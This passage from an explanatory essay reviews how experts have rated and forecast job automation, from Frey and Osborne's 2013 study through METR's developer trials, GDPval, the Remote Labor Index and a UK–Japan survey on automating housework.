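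The labels don't support that timeline. An occupation with a probability of 0.9 is more likely, according to the model, to resemble the ones the experts marked 1 than an occupation with a probability of 0.6. A job could get the same probability whether machines will take it over next year or in 2040. Frey and Osborne also found that most probabilities lay near 0 or 1, which they interpreted as two waves of automation with a slow period between them. Coelli and Borland think the pattern is more likely a by-product of the formula and of the nearly even split between 1s and 0s.

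Frey and Osborne's timescale of a decade or two was their own judgement about engineering. They thought it was already largely possible to automate any task that didn't involve one of the three obstacles, given enough data, and they expected the obstacles to last at least that long. They acknowledged the risks of such forecasts in their section on limitations, where they cited Armstrong and Sotala on how badly these predictions turn out and repeated a 1970 prediction attributed to Minsky, which he denied making.

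Other researchers later treated the experts' answers as if they had included the time horizon. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, writes that the workshop classified occupations by whether they were at risk in the next two decades. Frey and Osborne have themselves described the study inconsistently. In 2018 they wrote that it "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address pace. In 2020 Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

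All this makes the study very hard to score. It gives taxi drivers a 0.89 probability of being automatable. If Waymo's service means that the occupation is now automatable, the Brier score is $(0.89-1)^2 = 0.012$. If it doesn't, because the cars serve only some cities and rely on remote staff, the score is $(0.89-0)^2 = 0.79$, about 65 times worse. Frey and Osborne set no criteria for choosing between these. They say that one can judge whether an occupation is automatable only once somebody has automated it, "at some indeterminate point in the future", which means that a forecast of automation can never be proved wrong.

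Coelli and Borland tested the probabilities against changes in employment. Between 2013 and 2018, American employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7%. The model had given personal care aides a 0.74 probability of automation, but their number nearly doubled to more than two million. The probabilities predicted employment changes no better than an older method that sorts jobs by how routine they are. These results are a good reason not to use the 47% figure to forecast job losses, but Frey and Osborne had expressly declined to do that. Employment in an occupation can also grow while machines become able to do the work.

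### The three obstacles in 2026

The study's clearest forecasts were that jobs involving complex perception and manipulation, creative intelligence or social intelligence were unlikely to be automated over the next decade or two. A decade later, after the arrival of language models, Frey and Osborne (2023) asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated automation. They concluded that the obstacles had shrunk but would continue to limit automation.

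**Creative intelligence.** This obstacle has weakened most clearly in mathematics and programming. The model gave mathematicians a 0.047 probability of automation, and Frey and Osborne attributed such low numbers to the originality the work needs, quoting O*NET on extending knowledge in fields such as algebra and geometry. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, according to "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026). By July a counterexample found with another AI model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions, as Terence Tao explains in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026).

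Application software developers got a 0.042 probability of computerisation, although the same 2013 paper says that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable". That prediction has held up better than the probability. According to "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the changes an AI makes to the code. Neither programming nor mathematics is fully automated in the workshop's sense, which requires every task to be automated. But originality was supposed to protect these jobs, and it now protects them much less.

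In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne argue that generative AI recombines existing work and makes no conceptual leaps. Frey told Fortune (2023) that it suits "sequels rather than breakthroughs". They ask what instruction would have led a machine to Marcel Duchamp's idea of exhibiting a urinal as a sculpture. They argue that AI does best when there is a known goal to optimise, such as the score in a video game. This may help to explain why AI has advanced in mathematics, since a proof is either right or wrong and a machine can improve by checking. Their argument is still plausible for art, which has no such test.

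**Social intelligence.** In 2013 Frey and Osborne pointed out that chatbots could not pass for human even in typed conversation. Ten years later they had abandoned most of this argument and wrote that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be automated". They still considered in-person work and long relationships that depend on trust hard to automate. They note that Amazon gave big brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and left smaller contracts to AI. Some of this concerns customers' preferences, which affect adoption rather than what a machine can do.

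They also expected language models to keep making things up unless researchers found something new. The record in 2026 is mixed. Artificial Analysis (November 2026) reported in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly on a test of factual knowledge. A month earlier, the same firm put the figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% in "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...".

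Frey and Osborne said the problems of perception and manipulation were unlikely to be "fully resolved in the next decade or two", and that prediction has held up well for manipulation. Brooks's verdicts on robots that deliver parcels indoors or help old people support this. In 2023 Frey and Osborne made the same point as Langlois about simplifying a machine's surroundings, and gave the example of the stickers that guide Amazon's warehouse robots.

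Driving is a harder case. The workshop marked taxi drivers as automatable, and the 2013 paper mentions software that could already recognise roadworks. By 2023 Frey and Osborne were more cautious, writing that driverless vehicles were confined to fairly structured places such as harbours and mines, apart from trials of robot taxis, because open roads produce too many rare events. Waymo's service on city streets suggests that they had become too cautious, though a rare event did cause its trouble on the freeway in November 2026.

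The need for perception and manipulation has held up best as an obstacle to automation, but it hardly counts as one in the model. High-risk occupations require more manual dexterity on average than low-risk ones, 36 against 22 on O*NET's scale. Coelli and Borland found that all three measures of perception and manipulation were associated with higher predicted probabilities of automation. The model probably learned the relationship backwards because jobs that need originality and persuasion tend to need little manual skill. It gave roofers a 0.90 probability of automation, restaurant cooks 0.96 and writers 0.038.

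In 2013 Frey and Osborne found that better-paid and better-educated workers were safer from automation. That ordering now looks doubtful, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared more recent measures of exposure to AI and found higher exposure in better-paid occupations. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, since AI can help exposed workers as well as replace them.

Frey and Osborne's 2023 reappraisal also made a forecast that now looks wrong. It suggested that the upper limits of language models "may not be too far from those of current models", because training data was running short and training was very expensive. The results in mathematics and programming came only three years later. Their wider conclusion, that the obstacles would last for the foreseeable future, applies only "in the absence of major breakthroughs", so scoring it would require deciding whether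 the progress since then counts as one.

### The same occupations, judged by 774 people

Would a different group of experts have chosen different labels? Early in 2017 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, gave the 70 occupations to three much larger groups. The AI experts had published at leading AI conferences. The robotics experts were authors at a leading robotics conference or fellows of a professional society. The non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a news website. It received 548 responses from readers, of which Walsh's table of results covers 473. Each person sorted the occupations into those at risk and those not. (Oren Etzioni's survey of AI researchers a year earlier had offered a choice of periods instead.)

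| Group | People | Mean number at risk | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 29 | 10.1 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 33 | 10.8 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 37 | 10.9 |

The Oxford workshop had marked 37 of the 70 occupations as automatable. Both groups of experts marked fewer than that, and fewer than the public did. The difference between experts and non-experts is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but the difference between the two expert groups could be (p = 0.096). People who expected human-level machines to arrive later also tended to mark fewer occupations.

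Walsh points out that the non-experts' median was the same as the workshop's number. This may be partly because these readers reached the survey through an article where they had just read about Frey and Osborne's study. Walsh also presents the answers as judgements about the next two decades, a period the Oxford question had not mentioned, so the experts' numbers could be lower partly because they were answering a different question.

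The spread within each group is larger than the gap between them. The AI experts' counts had a standard deviation of almost 11, so many experts must have marked more occupations than the average non-expert did. Walsh reports how many occupations people marked but not which ones, and he did not retrain the model on the new answers, so we can't tell from his survey how they would have affected the 47% figure. The survey does suggest that one workshop's yes-or-no labels hid a good deal of disagreement, even about occupations chosen because their labels seemed reliable.

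### Forty-seven per cent or nine

The best-known objection is that Frey and Osborne gave everybody in an occupation the same probability of automation. People with the same job title do different things, and many of them do something that is hard to automate. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, give the example of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, whom the model had rated at 98%. Only 24% of these clerks could do their work without group work or dealing with people face to face. Among retail salespeople, rated at 92%, the figure was 4%.

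Arntz and colleagues therefore estimated the risk for individual workers, using PIAAC, an international survey in which people report what they do at work. The survey recorded only broad occupational groups, so each American worker could match several of Frey and Osborne's probabilities. They estimated how these probabilities varied with a worker's tasks and other characteristics, gave more weight to the matches that fitted the estimate, and repeated the two steps until the weights stopped changing. They then applied the result to other countries. In the United States, 9% of workers had an estimated probability of automation of at least 70%. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

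In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey doubt that the work of truck drivers, for example, varies enough to explain such a large difference. They also object that the estimates use sex, education and income, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate would be rated at lower risk of automation than a man who has driven for decades. Employers can also change the work to suit the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on their soil and weather, but tractors affected nearly all of them in rich countries.

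Coelli and Borland criticize the 47% estimate, but they agree that differences between workers in the same occupation do not seem to explain the gap. They attribute it mainly to the survey's use of only 39 broad groups. Suppose that half the people in one group are clerks with an automation probability of 0.95 and half are supervisors with a probability of 0.35. Rated separately, the clerks are above the 0.7 threshold for high risk. If the data cannot distinguish clerks from supervisors, everyone gets about 0.65 and no one counts as high risk. Averaging therefore moves the clerks below the threshold without showing that their work is any harder to automate.

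Arntz and colleagues' 9% is probably too low as a correction of Frey and Osborne's figure, though the point about bookkeepers and salespeople is a good one. It also relies on the same expert judgments, because Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, which came from the 70 labels. A mistake at the workshop about accountants would therefore carry over into both figures. An independent check needs new ratings, preferably of single tasks, like those Osborne later collected with other colleagues.

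## Ratings of what can be automated today

The Oxford workshop judged what the equipment of 2013 could automate, but readers treated its answers as a forecast for the 2030s. Osborne returned to the subject with two other colleagues in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence* (Duckworth, Graham and Osborne, 2019). They deliberately asked experts only about technology that already existed, and they asked about single tasks instead of whole jobs.

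Experts in machine learning have no special knowledge of what someone will invent in ten years or how quickly firms will buy it. A question about what AI can automate today doesn't require them to guess at either. Their answers are nowcasts, or estimates of the present, so people can check them immediately. For this reason, the approach also suits the test questions that the OECD has had experts rate.

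### Four answers and "unsure"

The question was "Do you believe that technology exists today that could automate these tasks?" For each task, the expert chose one of four answers or "unsure".

| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Not automatable today |
| 2 | Mostly not automatable today (human does most of it) |
| 3 | Could be mostly automated today (human still needed) |
| 4 | Completely automatable today |

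On this scale, a discharge letter that a model drafts and a doctor corrects would score 3, and one sent without anyone reading it first would score 4.

The 156 experts came mostly from machine learning, robotics and other parts of computer science, and almost all had academic experience in the field. Each saw five occupations and the five tasks that O*NET rates as most important in each. The 70 occupations in the survey ranged from chief executives and lawyers to roofers and dishwashers, with an emphasis on large occupations that the experts would know something about. The survey produced 4,599 ratings, or about 13 for each task. The experts' average confidence in their answers was 68%.

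Answering the question takes some guesswork because "could" covers both products on sale and systems that could be built from existing parts but haven't been. Duckworth and colleagues describe highly rated work as work that people could automate "with relatively little further attention to the underlying technology". An expert who answers 4 may therefore be predicting how an engineering project would turn out.

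### Weighing one expert against another

Duckworth and colleagues combined the thirteen answers using Independent Bayesian Classifier Combination, which assumes that every task has one true label and that each expert reports it with her own pattern of mistakes. They objected to averaging, the simplest method, because the answers are ordered categories, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

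Roughly, the method starts by giving each task a provisional label, such as its most common answer. It then counts how often each expert answered 1, 2, 3 or 4 for tasks with each label. Next it recalculates the labels, weighting each answer by that expert's record, and repeats these two steps until the labels and records stabilize. Experts who usually match the others get more weight, and those who answer at random get almost none. An expert who always rates one step too high is still useful, because the method treats her 4 as a probable 3.

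For a single task, the probability of each possible label $j$ is

$$P(j \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(j)\prod_k P(a_k \mid j)$$

where $a_k$ is the answer of expert $k$. Suppose there are only two labels, equally likely at the start. Anna has a record of being right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl of being right 60% of the time. Anna says that machines can do the task, and the other two say they can't. The case for "can" is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$ and the case for "can't" is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$, so the method gives "can" a probability of 80%. A simple vote would have gone against Anna.

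But nobody had an answer key, so Anna's 90% is the rate at which she matched labels that came from the group's own answers. This is good evidence of accuracy if the experts make their mistakes independently, since they would then seldom arrive at the same wrong answer. AI researchers read the same papers, though, and few of them have worked on a building site. If the others all underestimate how awkward a building site is, an expert who has poured concrete will disagree with them, and she will get a lower score as a result.

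Positioning construction forms, the moulds that hold wet concrete, received a combined rating of 4 (completely automatable). Duckworth and colleagues suspect that this rating was unreasonable, because changing conditions on site make a simple-sounding job complex. They also note that their method pushes labels towards 1 and 4 more than averaging does, which makes the experts look more decided than they were.

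### From 350 tasks to 2,067 activities

O*NET groups similar tasks into 2,067 work activities, such as routing mail to the correct destination. The experts' ratings covered 314 of these activities, according to an earlier version of the paper by Duckworth and colleagues, and a statistical model estimated ratings for the other 1,753.

The model was again a Gaussian process, this time a version that treats the four answers as ordered. It compared activities on 120 O*NET measures of skills, knowledge and abilities, up from nine in 2013. O*NET measures these for occupations, so each task has the scores of the occupation it belongs to. A hospital doctor's letter-writing and diagnosing therefore have identical scores, and the model can distinguish them only because other occupations share one activity but not the other.

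Duckworth and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it came within half a point of the experts' combined rating. The model's predictions were correct for 64.5% of activities. Because so many ratings lay near the middle, giving every activity the same average score was correct for 57.5%, which was better than two standard statistical methods. The 120 measures therefore improved accuracy by seven percentage points. This was accuracy in predicting expert opinion, as no machine attempted any of the tasks. Duckworth and colleagues left it to future research to test whether the model could identify activities that machines already do.

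Some of the largest disagreements between the model and the experts give a rough check.

| Work activity | Experts' combined rating | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Process customer bills or payments | 4.0 | 2.55 |
| Create electronic data backups | 4.0 | 2.86 |
| Record patient medical histories | 4.0 | 2.77 |
| Connect electrical components | 1.0 | 2.69 |
| Resolve customers' complaints | 1.0 | 2.31 |

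The experts were clearly right about bills and backups, which computers were already handling. The model may have been more accurate than the experts about medical histories, judging by the Dutch clinicians who must check every drafted letter. Complaints are harder to judge. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that machines could take over part of such work if somebody simplified it.

The average score across all activities was 2.65, slightly on the automatable side of the middle. Weighted by employment, eight times as much work fell between "mostly" and "completely" automatable as between "mostly not" and "not at all". This ratio is unreliable, because the earlier version of the paper reported it as four times using the same 4,599 ratings.

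Programming was one of the skills that most lowered an activity's estimated automatability score. Each extra point on O*NET's five-point scale for programming lowered the score by 0.14. Duckworth and colleagues wrote that the experts in their survey "are relatively safe, or misperceive themselves to be".

### Fifty-two experts in early 2025

Six years later, AI experts rated programming very differently. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, 52 people who had built or studied AI agents judged 844 tasks that workers do on a computer. They rated each task from 1 to 5 on both how far current systems could automate it and how much human involvement it needed. In 16 of the 104 occupations, including computer programmers, the most common judgement on human involvement was that an AI agent could handle the task entirely on its own.

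The two surveys are compatible, since each was about "today" and the technology changed between them. Newer ratings go out of date too. In 2025, mathematicians and aerospace engineers were the only two occupations for which the experts mostly thought continuous human involvement was essential. A year later, an AI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős.

At least two experts rated each task. The formula for Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of their agreement, is

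$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how much the experts disagreed about the same task, and $D_e$ is how much they would have disagreed if somebody had shuffled all the ratings among the tasks. Their alpha of 0.539 for what AI could automate means that the real disagreement was 46% of the shuffled kind. Knowing which task they were rating removed a little more than half of the disagreement. For the ratings of human involvement, alpha was 0.511.

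Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure for people who classify texts, advised drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8, and none from lower values. That may be too strict for such an open question. An average over hundreds of tasks can be informative even when single ratings are noisy. But anyone who looks up one task in the database relies on as few as two people, and another two might well have answered differently. Duckworth and colleagues had about 13 ratings per task, so a single unusual opinion would have affected their results less.

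Higher agreement would not have shown that the experts were right, for the same reason as with Anna. Somebody would have to try automating the work to find out.

### Timing sixteen developers

The 52 experts gave their ratings between January and May 2025. In almost the same months, researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, were timing programmers at work for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug reports and new features, that took about two hours each. The researchers used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used the code editor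 Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers collected predictions from the developers and from outside experts in economics and machine learning. The outside experts had a detailed description of the study, the projects and the developers' experience with AI. The predictions were about tools already available to everyone, so they tested knowledge of current AI more than foresight.

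| For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' prediction | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI made the developers slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them faster. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in time is 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but every group's forecast was well outside that range.

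Becker and colleagues caution against overgeneralizing from the result. The developers knew their code intimately, the projects averaged more than a million lines and had high standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. A beginner writing a small program might have saved a lot of time. The trial also measured whether AI helps a person, while the 52 experts judged whether AI could do the task alone. Still, the developers were free to ignore the tools. If an AI agent could have handled most of their tasks alone, it is hard to see why having one available would have slowed them down. The experts probably had simpler programming in mind or overestimated the tools.

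The measurement also went out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

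METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people who gained most from AI kept themselves or their tasks out of the trial. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, also made recruitment harder. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers apparently had some idea of where AI would help, even if they exaggerated how much.

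Later estimates are higher but rest on weaker evidence. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI multiplied the value of their work. They said 2 times for March 2026 and, looking back, 1.3 times for March 2025. Self-reports like these should be treated with caution, because the developers in the first trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower figures than any other group. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. This calculation assumes that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

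### Finished work, side by side with a professional's

A different kind of test gives the model a whole assignment and compares the result with a professional's work. OpenAI's GDPval does this for 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, took the tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and concluded that the best models were "approaching industry experts" in the quality of their work. This was quick progress from GPT-4o, which was then about 15 months old and had matched or beaten the professional in only 13.7% of comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

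The 2026 results come mainly from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. Models work through the 220 public GDPval tasks with a web browser and other tools, and are rated, much as chess players are, from blind comparisons of their outputs. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with a rating of 1890. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5. The rating compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether they have overtaken the professionals whose work they were approaching in 2025.

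*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, sets a harder test, using projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animated advertisements, architectural plans and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects have a median of 11.5 hours of human work and a median price of $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether the AI's work meets the brief at least as well, "such that it would be accepted by a reasonable client". The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

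The best rate was 2.5% at the launch in October 2025. By July 2026 it was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Some of the rise came from changes to the test setup that helped the models. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent now criticised each draft until it had no more objections or the money ran out.

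Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among the evaluators. This figure isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared directly with an alpha of 0.539. Nearly every project fails, and two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The 94.4% is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators agree on the few projects that might pass.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge tuned to match human verdicts on older models. But the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model, and an evaluator would notice how crude the model was only by opening it in the right software. An expert who rates AI from sample outputs could make the same mistake.

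### Why the answers for "now" differ

In October 2026 Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, published *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), which compared AI with accountants, whom the Oxford workshop had labelled automatable in 2013. Twelve junior accountants attempted four well-defined tasks and scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. A month later *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test on which the best model scored 12%. The same models can produce both results because the tests were designed for different purposes.

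Results depend heavily on who picks the tasks. Mercor used simplified versions of tasks from its own accounting test. The Remote Labor Index leans towards video, audio and 3D design, which require agents to operate graphical software, something current agents do badly. GDPx covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and its makers deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. A later article, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), calls it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, as GDPval does, when AI's effects are so uneven. GDPx's choice of fields is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but GDPval's is better for finding out how much ordinary work AI can do.

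The tests also differ in how they compare models with people. In Mercor's test, qualified accountants often failed too, so a model could outperform them with a score well below perfect. On the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer's version is the standard, so it passes by definition. A second freelancer would surely fall short of the first on some projects, but there is no published figure for how often, so it is hard to say how far 15.8% is from human performance.

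Longer work isn't always harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate does not fall as projects take people longer. Models fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly, and finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. An expert who estimates what AI can do from how long the work takes people will misjudge a mix of projects like this one.

None of these tests covers a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) compare the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third test. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks come with clear instructions and all the files needed, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. The Remote Labor Index leaves out any project that involves talking to the client. The developers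 in METR's study, by contrast, worked on projects with years of history and unwritten standards, which may be part of why AI helped them so little in early 2025.

Tests also take time to run, especially when people have to grade every file. The July results from the Remote Labor Index, for example, came out before GPT-6 Astra. Experts can answer a survey about a new model the week it appears, although some researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave future dates for things AI could already do.

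## Surveys that offered several dates, or "never", as answers

A government deciding what to teach people who will look for work in 2035 needs more than experts' ratings of today's AI, so some researchers have asked the same experts about several dates at once. An expert with a strict idea of what counts as automating a task will probably apply it to every date. The change between her answers indicates how fast she expects AI to improve, even if her answers are hard to compare with anyone else's.

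### Two-fifths of paid tasks by 2023

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Two were mainstream conferences, ICML and IJCAI, held one after the other in Stockholm. The third, in Prague, was about human-level AI and included the annual meeting on artificial general intelligence. The researchers approached attendees at random, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from Prague attendees.

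The first question was about "human tasks", meaning all the different tasks that people are currently paid to do. Respondents estimated the percentage of these tasks that AI could feasibly complete at present, in five years and in ten years. The median answers were 21.5% for 2018, 40% for 2023 and 60% for 2028.

The answers behind these medians covered the whole range of possibilities, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that they had "minimal value for quantitative forecasting". Even the answers for 2018, which were estimates of the present rather than forecasts, varied widely, perhaps because people read the question differently or knew little about work outside their own field.

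Other questions named a share of tasks and asked how many years until there was a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that AI could do them as well as a typical person. For a 50% chance, the median answers were 10 years for half of all tasks, 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. When a single system had to do 90% of tasks, instead of many specialised ones, the median rose from 25 to 32.5 years.

The median of ten years for half of all tasks is a little later than the earlier answers imply. If the share rose steadily from 40% in five years to 60% in ten, it would reach half in seven and a half years. Medians from two questions need not match exactly, but people may have answered a little differently when they had to name a date instead of a share.

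People at the human-level AI conference expected the biggest changes sooner. *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the study, reports that attendees of the different conferences gave similar answers about the coming decade. But those at the human-level AI conference gave even odds to AI doing 90% of tasks within 15 years, compared with 25 years for the whole sample. Their ranges were also narrower. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to go to a conference about it, so these differences don't show that they knew more. The long-range medians for the whole sample therefore depend on how many people the researchers recruited at that conference, in Prague.

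The survey also included four questions to check calibration, though some of the outcomes were still unknown when the paper appeared. Of the 157 respondents the researchers counted as experts, 41 answered 0% or 100% to at least one of these questions, a level of certainty that few forecasts justify.

### Can anyone check the 40%?

The five years ended in the summer of 2023. To check whether AI could do 40% of human tasks by then, someone would need a list of tasks (which O*NET can supply), a rule for weighting them, and a test of what AI could do at the time.

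Whether tasks are counted equally or weighted by working time makes a large difference. By the method of Eloundou and colleagues, 44% of massage therapists' tasks are exposed to language models, including planning treatment, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these tasks take up only 16% of a therapist's working time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about unique tasks, which suggests counting each task once, however rarely anyone does it, but a respondent could easily have pictured hours of work instead.

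The available tests of AI start too late or cover too little. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) rates all 19,265 O*NET tasks on whether a leading language model with the usual tools could do them to a professional standard, but only for the models of 2026. The results from Mertens and colleagues cover only written work, and only leading models from the second quarter of 2024 onwards. Mazeika and colleagues tested AI on whole freelance projects, which can fail because of one bad part even if AI does the rest well.

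The evidence allows only a rough estimate of how many tasks AI can do now. Mertens and colleagues tested 6,648 of O*NET's nearly 19,000 tasks, and 60% of the models' outputs passed. If we treat every untested task as a failure, AI could do about 21% of all tasks. This estimate may be too low, because the 41 models included small ones and other machines can do some of the untested tasks. It may also be too high, because many of the tested tasks were only partly text and the models did only the written part.

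The word "feasibly" is also a problem. If it covers systems that somebody could have built by 2023 but didn't, no test of existing models can show that 40% was too high. The forecast therefore cannot be scored as it stands. Researchers could still test a model from 2023 on a random sample of office tasks, which would give a fair answer for that kind of work. The 60% forecast is for the summer of 2028, so they still have time to agree on the tasks, the weights and the pass mark.

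### Housework in Britain and Japan

In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked about household work, which O*NET leaves out because it is unpaid. Between September 2020 and June 2021, 65 experts in the UK and Japan estimated what share of the time people spend on 17 household tasks could be automated in five and ten years. Asking about time avoids part of the massage therapist problem, because a quick chore no longer counts as much as a long one within the same task.

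Lehdonvirta and colleagues objected that the Oxford workshop had treated the opinions of one group of researchers as objective facts. They therefore looked for similar numbers of women and men, and for people from universities, company research and business. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the others' anonymous answers and can then revise their own. Those who gave the highest and lowest estimates for each task had to explain them. Of the 65 experts, 57 changed at least some answers, but the average standard deviation of the ten-year estimates fell only from 28 to 24 percentage points.

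| Task | Share of time in 5 years | Share of time in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Other shopping | 39% | 50% |
| Using services | 37% | 52% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Gardening | 27% | 40% |
| Household and car maintenance | 25% | 36% |
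| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Making and mending clothes | 22% | 29% |
| Pet care | 21% | 32% |
| Interacting with a child | 15% | 22% |
| Escorting a child outside the home | 14% | 24% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |
| Mean | 27% | 39% |

The experts mostly agreed about which tasks were easier to automate, but not about how much machines could do. The most pessimistic expert's ten-year estimates averaged 9% across all the tasks, and the most optimistic expert's averaged 72%.

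The figures for care also mix feasibility with adoption. Lehdonvirta and colleagues told the experts to consider only what was technically possible, but many couldn't or wouldn't. Most of their explanations for low estimates concerned privacy, the child's development or what society would tolerate. One expert called care "the very last thing society will ever accept as suitable for automated services". Another pointed out that companies build what people are likely to use, so demand affects what becomes possible.

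### Does doing the ironing make a better forecaster?

British experts gave higher estimates than Japanese ones, 32% against 24% for five years and 42% against 36% for ten. (The paper's discussion gives the British ten-year estimates as 33% higher, but that is the five-year difference. The ten-year estimates were about 17% higher.) Splitting each country's experts by gender shows where the difference comes from.

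| Average estimate | UK women | UK men | Japanese women | Japanese men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 28.1% | 34.1% | 26.3% | 22.2% |
| In 10 years | 38.0% | 45.6% | 37.5% | 35.3% |

The women in the two countries nearly agreed, so almost all of the national difference is between British and Japanese men.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that personal experience is part of the reason. Working-age men in Japan spend 18% as much time on domestic work as women do, compared with 56% in the UK. Japanese men in expert jobs may have done very little of it. Those who gave low estimates often wrote that few people would pay for expensive household machines. A Japanese woman argued that people would, because they already buy expensive vacuum cleaners and rice cookers that they use every day.

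This is plausible, but lack of experience cannot by itself make people pessimistic, because British men also do less housework than British women and were the most optimistic group. Experience may affect how much a person thinks households want a machine, which matters because the experts kept bringing demand into their answers. The evidence is also thin, because with 65 people split into four groups, a few unusual experts could produce gaps of this size, and the groups may have differed in age or other ways.

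Profession mattered about as much as country. Ten-year estimates averaged 35% among experts in company research and start-ups, 40% among academics and 42% among business people. The business people chose exactly 50% unusually often, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues think may reflect doubt. In an average, a 50% from someone who has no idea counts the same as a 50% from someone who has worked out that machines could do half the job.

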